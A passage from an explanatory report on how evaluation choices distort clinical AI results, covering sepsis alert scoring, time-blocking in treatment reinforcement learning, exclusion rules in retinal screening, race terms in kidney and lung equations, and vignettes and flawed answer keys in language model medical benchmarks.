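After choosing time zero, researchers still have to decide which of a patient's many scores to compare with it. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 672 scores during a week in hospital. The methods of Tuttle and colleagues show why version 2's AUROC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction.

The per-patient figure uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This favours the model in two ways. If a patient triggers a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarm does not count. And the median stay was only 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm.

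For the per-prediction figure, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. At a threshold of 25, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it sounds, to spare staff from repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute this to early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and cause the later, correct alert to be muted.

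Per-prediction results also vary between studies. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours with a model trained on their own hospitals' records, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic supplies without local training. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the model could not score higher just by assigning more risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

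Do and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a model they had trained on American intensive care records to predict sepsis within six hours. They tested it on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, 10.3% of them with sepsis. Fixed-horizon scoring uses a single prediction made six hours before onset, peak scoring uses each patient's highest score before onset, and continuous scoring uses every hourly score.

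Patients without sepsis have no onset, so researchers must choose an end point for them. They can use the end of the record, or match each patient to someone with sepsis and use that person's time of onset. The table gives the AUROC in Berlin without matching and how much matching changed the AUROC in each dataset.

| Scoring method | AUROC in Berlin | Change with matching, American data | Change with matching, Berlin |
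|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | 0.61 | −0.14 | Little change |
| Continuous | 0.67 | −0.06 | Little change |
| Peak score | About 0.67 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Matching lowers the fixed-horizon result on the American data because it removes an easy comparison. Without matching, the evaluation compares patients who are about to develop sepsis with patients who are about to be discharged, who are usually stable. Fixed-horizon scoring also doesn't reflect bedside use, since nobody there knows when a patient is exactly six hours from onset.

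A patient's peak score depends partly on how many scores the patient has. Suppose each hourly score has an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold by accident. A patient with 5 scores has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a patient with 48 scores has about a 62% chance. In Berlin, patients without sepsis tended to have more scores, because the scores of patients with sepsis stopped counting at onset. Peak scoring therefore made the model look worse, whereas in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, short stays among patients without sepsis made the model look better.

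The same effect may have lowered the figures for Epic's first model, because Kamran and colleagues also used peak scores. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours, and the first sign of treatment usually came even sooner. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and all their scores could count unless staff ordered one of the same tests or treatments. An AUROC of 0.47 may therefore understate how well the model ranked patients at any given moment. The effect does not change the finding that the model flagged only 20% of sepsis patients before doctors acted, because that figure does not depend on patients without sepsis.

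The best method depends on how the hospital uses the score. Per-patient results suit a decision made once per stay, such as adding someone to a watchlist, while a nurse who answers alerts all day needs per-prediction results. Do and colleagues prefer continuous scoring because it resembles constant monitoring, and they used it to estimate the workload in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of approaching sepsis, patients who never developed sepsis would each have triggered 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Muting alarms for four hours reduced this to 0.14 an hour.

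### Treatment policies and four-hour blocks

Timing errors can do more damage when software recommends treatment. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose a series of actions by rewarding it for good results, such as a patient's survival. In medicine, developers usually train the software on past patients' records. This produces a policy, a rule that recommends a treatment for each condition the patient might be in.

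Clinicians take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, whereas most of these methods work in regular time steps. Developers therefore divide each record into blocks of equal length and combine everything in a block into one description of the patient and one treatment. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trace the usual four-hour length to the "AI Clinician", a 2018 study of sepsis treatment by Komorowski and colleagues. Of the 13 sepsis studies they list, 10 used only four-hour blocks. Some researchers use longer blocks, such as the 24-hour blocks in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026), which acknowledges that they may miss a rapid deterioration.

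Averaging data over blocks of time can mix up causes and effects. Suppose a patient's blood glucose averages 7 between 4:00 and 8:00. At 8:10 it reaches 14, at 8:24 a nurse increases the insulin, and by 11:00 it is down to 8. The average for the block from 8:00 to 12:00 is 11. The table shows what a policy would learn from two ways of preparing this record.

| Source of the patient's condition | Glucose when insulin was increased | What is wrong |
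|---|---|---|
| Same block as the treatment | 11 | Includes the reading of 8, which came after the insulin |
| Preceding block | 7 | Omits the reading of 14, which prompted the insulin |

Taking both from the same block gives the policy information from the future. It learns to choose the 8:24 dose partly from an 11:00 reading, which no one at the bedside could have yet. Test records prepared the same way also contain the later reading, so the policy performs well on them and the error goes unnoticed until someone tries the policy on a patient.

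Sun and Tang prevent this by pairing the treatment in each block with observations of the patient from the block before. But the data given to the policy then show a nurse increasing insulin at a normal glucose of 7 and glucose averaging 11 afterward, so the insulin appears to have raised it.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this reversal happens in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they found 39,342 cases in which staff increased the insulin after a high glucose reading and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it after a low one. Taking observations from the preceding block reversed the apparent order of reading and response in more than 70% of these cases, and longer blocks reversed more. The median delay between a high reading and the response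 was 14 minutes, so even a one-hour block will usually contain both. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

### A simulated trial

To find out whether these errors matter, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin devices. A program simulating a competent but imperfect clinician adjusted the insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers recorded its decisions and trained three kinds of policy on the original record and on versions divided into 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps. They then tested the policies on virtual patients not used in training.

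For the two methods that try to improve on past treatment, the policies trained on the original record did best and clearly beat the simulated clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the clinician whose decisions it learned from, and some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original record. When trained on blocks, the third method, which only imitates past decisions, let glucose reach an extreme level that ended nearly every simulation early.

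Developers normally have no simulator, so they estimate a policy's performance from past records. Frost and colleagues did this too, using a standard method that trains a second model to predict the policy's results. When they used records divided into two-hour or four-hour blocks, the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved on the virtual patients. The second model had learned from the same reversed sequences, so it rated the policy's mistakes as good decisions. Estimates from the original record were reasonably accurate.

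Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records, while three had run a trial on people. Forty-three had divided their data into regular time steps.

Shorter steps solve only part of the problem. The 10-minute version kept events in the right order, and estimates based on it were fairly accurate, but most policies trained on it still did no better than the simulated clinician. A dose that the clinician had left unchanged for two hours appeared in the data as 12 separate decisions. A policy trained on such records learns to choose doses as if they could be changed every 10 minutes, so it may choose one that is unsafe to leave running for longer.

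Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on real records of sepsis patients. Under one of their two training methods, policies with one-hour and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall, but the pattern changed under the other. They had to estimate performance from past records, so their results are weaker evidence than a simulator's. The choice of time zero also affects their data. Each record runs from up to 28 hours before sepsis onset to up to 52 hours after it, but a doctor using the policy on a new patient would not know that onset was 28 hours away.

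Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real times of decisions. The policy then learns the value of a treatment from this sum:

value of a treatment = r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

Here r is the reward collected until the next decision, Δt is the time until that decision, and V(s′) is the expected value of the patient's condition at that point. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99 during training, makes later rewards count slightly less. With equal blocks, Δt is always one step, so the policy never learns that a dose may have to last ten minutes or two hours.

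The trial probably cannot predict how large the harm would be in a real hospital. Its virtual patients are simpler than real ones, and its clinician made decisions at random times, whatever the patient's condition. Real doctors and nurses return sooner to a patient who worries them, so keeping their true decision times would also reveal to the policy when they were worried, which is another form of label leakage.

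## Choosing which patients, measurements and racial categories go in

The choice of time zero determines which scores count in an evaluation. Other rules determine which patients get a score and which measurements and categories go into it. These rules usually have a technical justification, but accuracy measured only on the included patients doesn't show how accurate the scores would be for the excluded ones.

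### Sepsis patients without a blood count

Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, a routine test of red cells, white cells and platelets. Epic had advised ignoring version 2's scores for such patients because the scores varied widely without this test.

The reported results use thresholds that caught 60% of the remaining sepsis cases. The last column below shows that percentage recalculated with the excluded patients counted as missed.

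| Health system | Sepsis incidence before exclusion | Sepsis cases excluded | Sepsis incidence after exclusion | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 30.1% | 4.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 20.0% | 1.8% | 48% |

At Michigan, 1,345 sepsis cases remained after the exclusion. If they were 69.9% of the total, the hospital had about 1,924 cases and the rule removed about 579. The model caught 807 of the 1,345 cases, which is 60% of those remaining but 42% of the estimated total. The PPV would stay at 13%, because patients without a score trigger no alerts. The AUROC would fall from 0.82 to about 0.72 if the model ranked the excluded patients no better than chance.

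Confusion and low blood pressure can raise a patient's SOFA score by 2 points without any blood test, so many of the excluded patients were probably visibly ill when they arrived. Excluding such patients is reasonable, because a score that swings widely for lack of data could mislead staff, and a doctor who is already ordering cultures and antibiotics has little use for an alert.

But the exclusion also depends on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood, which according to Wong and colleagues varies with staffing routines, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. Emory had the largest share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department, yet the rule excluded the fewest cases there. Faster blood tests are a likely explanation. The same patient could therefore count as a sepsis case at Emory but be excluded from the results at Michigan.

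The rule also affects the comparison between the two versions of the model. It did not apply to version 1, but the researchers left the same patients out of version 1's results to keep the two groups identical. The comparison therefore ignores any patient for whom version 1 had a usable score and version 2 had none.

### Photographs too poor to grade

A system can also exclude a patient because a measurement is poor. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients to screen for it and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take ten weeks to reply. Google developed a system that can give a result in under ten minutes.

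Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system at 11 Thai clinics. They found a tension between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could produce. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard to avoid unreliable results. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal Physician's review *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39% for image rejection in a related Thai trial, so some patients probably faced a much higher chance of rejection than others.

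Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs.

Referring a patient whose image is unreadable is cautious only if the patient goes to the appointment. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Attendance in Thailand may well have been different, but a screening program that counts every referral as a safe outcome will overlook the patients who never arrive.

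The nurses may have been wrong about the photographs. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a test on Thai images before the deployment, expert reviewers examined a sample of images where the software and a local grader disagreed about whether the image was gradable. They sided with the software 70.9% of the time. The test excluded 4,595 of its 29,943 images, about 15%, because the software, the local grader or both had called them ungradable. On the rest, the software detected 96.8% of moderate or worse retinopathy and the local graders 73.4%. Because they excluded ungradable images, these figures could not show that some patients would go home without a result.

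During the Thai research, Google's team had eye specialists review ungradable images alongside patients' medical records, instead of having the clinic automatically refer every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys without lowering the model's quality standard, but it used the time of specialists whose workload the system was supposed to reduce.

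*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The trial excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all. In a commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) noted that software might judge image quality more objectively than hurried staff, though they called this benefit "implied but unproven".

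In a later deployment in India, the quality rule affected older patients most. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The system classed 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, while specialists judged 13.1% ungradable. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from everyone else. Patients over 60 made up about a third of the sample and more than half of the rejections. Older people more often have cataracts or other clouding of the eye, and their pupils may not open fully.

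At the Indian sites, staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If all three failed, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again. If the system still could not grade an eye, they referred the patient. On the photographs that both the system and the specialists could grade, the system detected 97.0% of severe disease. It also rejected 947 photographs as ungradable, almost four times as many as the 257 in which it found severe disease, so these may account for much of the specialists' extra work.

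Brant and colleagues say that Google set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. Lowering it can lead to missed disease. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different system, at a community health centre in India, that rejected only four of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. The system found retinopathy in 18.2% of eyes, while the human graders found it in 28.9%. It also caught only about a quarter of the cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Accepting poor images probably explains only part of this, since the system may simply have been less accurate. But a patient who gets a normal result from a cloudy photograph, unlike one whose photograph is rejected, doesn't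 know that the eye still needs checking and so has no reason to come back.

The clinics that most need automated screening may take the worst photographs. The Hospitalist reported that, in research at Temple University, photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A developer who tests only on photographs from eye clinics would underestimate how many patients the quality rule will turn away.

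### A race term in the kidney equation

Some input decisions concern how people are categorized. Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly, because that requires giving the patient a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories instead calculate an estimated filtration rate (eGFR) from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. A high level suggests that the kidneys are clearing it slowly.

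An equation that researchers published in 2009, and that many American laboratories adopted, used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.4. In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney when their eGFR is 20 or lower.

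| Equation | eGFR if he is Black | eGFR if he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| 2009 equation without the race term | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 19.8 | 19.8 |

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so some patients could start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant only if they were not Black. The estimate had to fall to 20, and a Black patient's estimate reached 20 when the rest of the formula gave about 17.3. If that figure fell by 2 points a year, the race term would delay the start of the patient's waiting time by about 16 months.

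The term was included because, in the studies used to develop the equation, Black participants had higher measured filtration on average than other participants with the same creatinine. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but there was little evidence for that explanation. The multiplier was the same for a Black bodybuilder and a frail Black man of 80, and the equation had no agreed value for someone with one Black parent. Race is also a social category that hospitals record inconsistently. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* that critics in the United Kingdom questioned a similar ethnicity adjustment because it could affect referrals to specialists and eligibility for transplants.

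*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, introduced the 2021 equation and compared the old and new estimates with directly measured filtration. The old equation overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one, which omits race, underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, widening the difference in error between the groups. Adding cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle, made the race-free estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference, but the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it.

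From January 2023, the American transplant network required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to correct their waiting times for a kidney. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,000 patients had been credited with extra waiting time, about two years on average. Because donated kidneys are scarce, moving these patients up made others wait longer.

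Critics of removal note that a lower eGFR does not always help the patient. Doctors use eGFR to reduce doses of some drugs and to withhold others, such as the diabetes drug metformin, so an underestimate can deny a patient safe treatment and may weaken a course of chemotherapy. It can also rule out a healthy relative as a kidney donor or keep a patient out of a drug trial. Because an overestimate delays a transplant, the better equation depends partly on the decision being made, although a laboratory normally reports one number for all decisions. For decisions near a cut-off, measuring cystatin C or the filtration rate itself seems better than arguing over which average error to accept.

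### How large a healthy lung should be

Lung function equations have used race to set the expected result. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the software compares the volume of air with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations set the expected volume lower for Black patients, often by 10% to 15%.

Suppose a man breathes out 3.0 litres in one second and the expected volume is 4.0 litres. His result is 75% of that, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. If the software lowers the expected volume by 15%, to 3.4 litres, because he is Black, the same breath is 88% of the expected volume and he counts as healthy.

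Defenders of the adjustment pointed to average differences in lung volume between racial groups of healthy volunteers, which they linked partly to body proportions such as trunk length relative to leg length. Opponents answered that polluted air, poverty and poor nutrition in childhood also reduce lung volume, so an equation that treats the lower average as normal may hide the damage. The volunteers' measurements alone cannot separate these causes.

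Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated the effects of switching the United States from race-adjusted equations to ones that use the same standard for all races. About 12.5 million people would move into or out of a category of lung impairment. Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways would rise 141% among Black people and fall 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. Yet the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, use of health care and death about equally well.

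Accuracy in predicting these outcomes therefore gives little reason to prefer either set. A Black patient with a lower result may receive treatment or compensation earlier, but the same result could disqualify the patient from firefighting or lead a surgeon to advise against removing a lung tumour. White patients near the cut-off could lose benefits even though their breathing has not changed.

### When these numbers reach an AI system

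AI systems use the results of these equations as inputs and labels, though the equations themselves are not AI. A common definition of chronic kidney disease is an eGFR below 60 for at least three months. If a developer takes that diagnosis from records that used the 2009 equation, race affects the label even if it is absent from the inputs. The data scientist described earlier who switched from a heart outcome to kidney function would have had to check which equation produced the numbers. Changing the equation also changes the inputs to a model already in use. Even with no change in his kidneys, the 60-year-old's eGFR would drop from 21.5 to 19.8 if he is Black and rise from 18.5 to 19.8 if he is not.

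A model that omits race may still use measurements that work less well for some patients. Zhao and colleagues cite reviews showing that pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, can give falsely high readings in people with darker skin. A model that uses those readings may underestimate how ill these patients are. A model may also be able to infer race from its other inputs. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) reports that deep learning models can detect a patient's race from the electrical trace of the heartbeat.

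Not all developers consider such a category a mistake. British researchers included ethnicity and deprivation in the QRISK family of heart-disease scores after older tools proved unevenly accurate across White, South Asian and Black patients. Zhao and colleagues describe this as progress that still requires checks within each group. A heart score predicts an event that researchers can later observe, so they can test whether including ethnicity improves the prediction. The lung equations define what counts as a healthy result, and no later event can confirm that standard in the same way.

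Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe Encoding Equity, an initiative by American medical societies to identify inappropriate uses of race in models and guidelines. A search for the word "race" would not find Epic's blood-count rule or Google's image threshold, although both also determine which patients the systems work for. At Michigan, whether Epic's system worked for a patient depended on how soon a laboratory returned a blood count. In India, whether a patient was over 60 often determined whether Google's system worked.

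## Who prepares the case and the answer key for a language model

Rules about missing blood counts and blurred photographs remove some patients before a model scores them. A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary words, and a person often prepares its whole input. Many tests use vignettes, which are patient cases written for the test. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies testing language models in health care used real patient data.

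### What a vignette already contains

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has been exhausted for weeks, her knee is bad again, she gets heartburn on the stairs, she has run out of blood pressure tablets and her new job is stressful. A clinician might turn this into a vignette about a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure and three weeks of burning chest discomfort that comes on with exertion and stops with rest.

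In writing the vignette, the clinician has already done much of the diagnostic work. The clinician made the chest symptom the main complaint, although the woman mentioned it third. The knee and the job are left out, and her blood pressure comes first because it makes heart disease more likely. The clinician replaced "heartburn", which suggests a stomach problem, with the textbook description of angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. The clinician also asked whether the discomfort stops with rest, which she had not mentioned. A model that answers "angina" has recognised a standard description, but given only her message, it might not have noticed the stairs or asked about rest.

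Exam questions give even more help when they list the possible answers. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 949 diagnosis questions from a widely used set of medical exam questions. It got 82.1% right with the answer options and 59.9% without them. Without the options, removing test results lowered its accuracy to 51.3%, and removing the symptom history lowered it to 38.0%. A patient at home may have no test results and may describe the symptoms incompletely.

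### Members of the public with a model's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed where the best course of action fell on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

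Each participant received one or two scenarios and had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind that choice. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

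| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing an action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

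The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary facts. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also lost correct suggestions after the models had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions.

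Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from the study to estimate how much each step contributed to the loss of accuracy. Accuracy at naming a condition fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own wording replaced the doctors', and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. The remaining drop, to 34%, came from what participants did with the answers. The sizes of the first two drops depend on the order of the steps, so the split between them is rough. But about half the loss occurred after the model had answered, and better vignettes would not have revealed it.

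Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did. When another language model played the patient, the results were better than with real people and only weakly related to real people's results.

The participants were healthy people acting out a doctor's description, so even this study began with a prepared case. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels but has no written description to consult, and may be more motivated to describe it carefully. All three models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current language models are not ready for direct patient care. The evidence for that conclusion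 is strongest for the models they tested. A newer model might ask better questions, but a study would still have to show that people act on its answers.

### A reasoning model in the emergency department

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared physicians with OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through intermediate steps before answering. Five of the six experiments used written cases. The o1-preview model listed the correct diagnosis among its candidates in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians working without AI help in an earlier study.

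The sixth experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two experienced physicians read the same information and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

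| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the first physician was only 2 patients. The differences were significant at the first two points but not at admission.

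The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) lists what the researchers took from each record but does not identify who extracted it. The text came directly from the hospital's system, so nobody had rewritten it for teaching, but nurses and doctors had written it. The triage information included a nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The later information included the emergency physician's reasoning and then the admitting doctor's assessment and plan, which would normally name a suspected illness.

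This resembles the label leakage in sepsis alerts, where an order for antibiotics reveals what a doctor suspects. The comparison between o1 and the two physicians is still fair because all three read the same notes, but it doesn't measure how well o1 would do if it had to question the patient itself. The researchers also sampled only patients whom the hospital later admitted, and nobody knows at triage who those patients will be. The results may not apply to the many people whom emergency departments send home.

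Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's opinion can change a model's answer. They gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the list included the correct diagnosis, the models named it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often, probably in part because they copied it. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models named it an average of 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. A model that does well when doctors' notes are good may therefore do worse when they are poor.

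Outside experts disagreed about how much the Science study proved. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called its evaluation methods exemplary but objected that the cases were "curated for teaching" and contained only text. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey said the emergency department task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the study did not examine which patients the model got wrong.

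Brodeur and colleagues largely accept the point about curation. They write that many medical benchmarks, including several of their own, rely on clinicians to "clean up" cases and may overstate how well models would do with messier data. Faisal's objection about teaching cases applies more to the first five experiments than to the sixth, which used ordinary hospital notes. Results from the sixth suggest that teaching cases cannot explain all of the model's success, but they come from 76 patients at one academic hospital.

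### Rewriting patients' questions

If models do better on tidy cases, a developer could have software tidy a patient's question before the model answers it. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,697 questions that patients had sent to doctors through an online service. A language model rewrote each question as a short third-person case description that kept the medical facts, left out emotional language and irrelevant details, and ended by asking for the most likely diagnosis.

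Five models then answered both versions. The researchers compared each answer with a list of plausible diagnoses, some of which they classed as highly likely or too dangerous to miss. The table shows the range across the five models, with the original doctors' replies for comparison.

| Measure | Patients' own wording | Neutral rewrite | Doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnoses that were plausible | 78–84% | 83–88% | 83% |
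| Highly likely diagnoses mentioned | 64–74% | 47–55% | 41% |
| Dangerous diagnoses mentioned | 27–44% | 25–29% | 17% |
| Diagnoses suggested per answer | 4.5–7.5 | 3.4–3.8 | 2.2 |
| Answers that said the diagnosis was uncertain | 59–95% | 14–23% | 45% |

After the rewrite, all five models gave shorter lists with a higher share of plausible diagnoses, but they missed more of the likely and dangerous ones. GPT-5-mini changed most, with the share of dangerous diagnoses it mentioned falling from 44.3% to 25.3%. The models also expressed less uncertainty, which is also worrying because many of the patients had given too little information for anyone to make a diagnosis.

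The rewritten question may explain part of this. The rewriting model was instructed not to ask for a list of possibilities, so a model that gave a shorter list may just have been answering the question. A fairer comparison would end both versions with the same question. In a further test, removing only the patients' own guesses and irrelevant details made little difference, while changing the format or tone had a larger effect. Li and colleagues do not call either version better, since a long list may help a doctor who wants to rule things out but alarm a patient.

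These results also depend on the answer key. Three other language models wrote it, and a diagnosis counted if at least two agreed on it. When two clinicians checked the key for 50 questions, both added a missing dangerous diagnosis for 20% of the questions, and at least one did so for 56%.

### Errors in an answer key

Language models helped write the answer key for MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can read a patient's case and work out a medical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness. GPT-3.5 matched cases to 55 calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and computer scripts did the arithmetic. This produced 11,000 questions with reference answers, far more than physicians could easily have written.

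In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the original version of the benchmark. AI agents did most of the checking, working out new answers to the 1,047 test questions without seeing the old ones. The researchers accepted a new answer only if most of five attempts agreed. At least 286 of the original answers (27.3%) appeared to be wrong. Of these, 220 differed too much from the new answer, and 66 belonged to questions that the agents judged unanswerable.

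Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed questions, one physician per question. They agreed with the new answer 37 times and with the original 10 times. Those proportions do not apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose cases where the two answers were far apart. Even if every answer the agents had not disputed was right, Ye and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the original answers were wrong, compared with at most 9% of the new ones.

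Some of the errors were simple. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded an impossible value. One script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice. One question required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

Other questions had more than one defensible answer. A case might cover several weeks without the question specifying which day to score. Official rules also change. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them into an equivalent amount of morphine. For someone taking 80 milligrams of methadone a day, older American guidance multiplies the dose by 12, giving 960 milligrams of morphine, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7, giving 376. Some state guidelines still reflect the older rule. More careful checking would correct the blood test, but someone has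 to choose which methadone rule the answer key uses.

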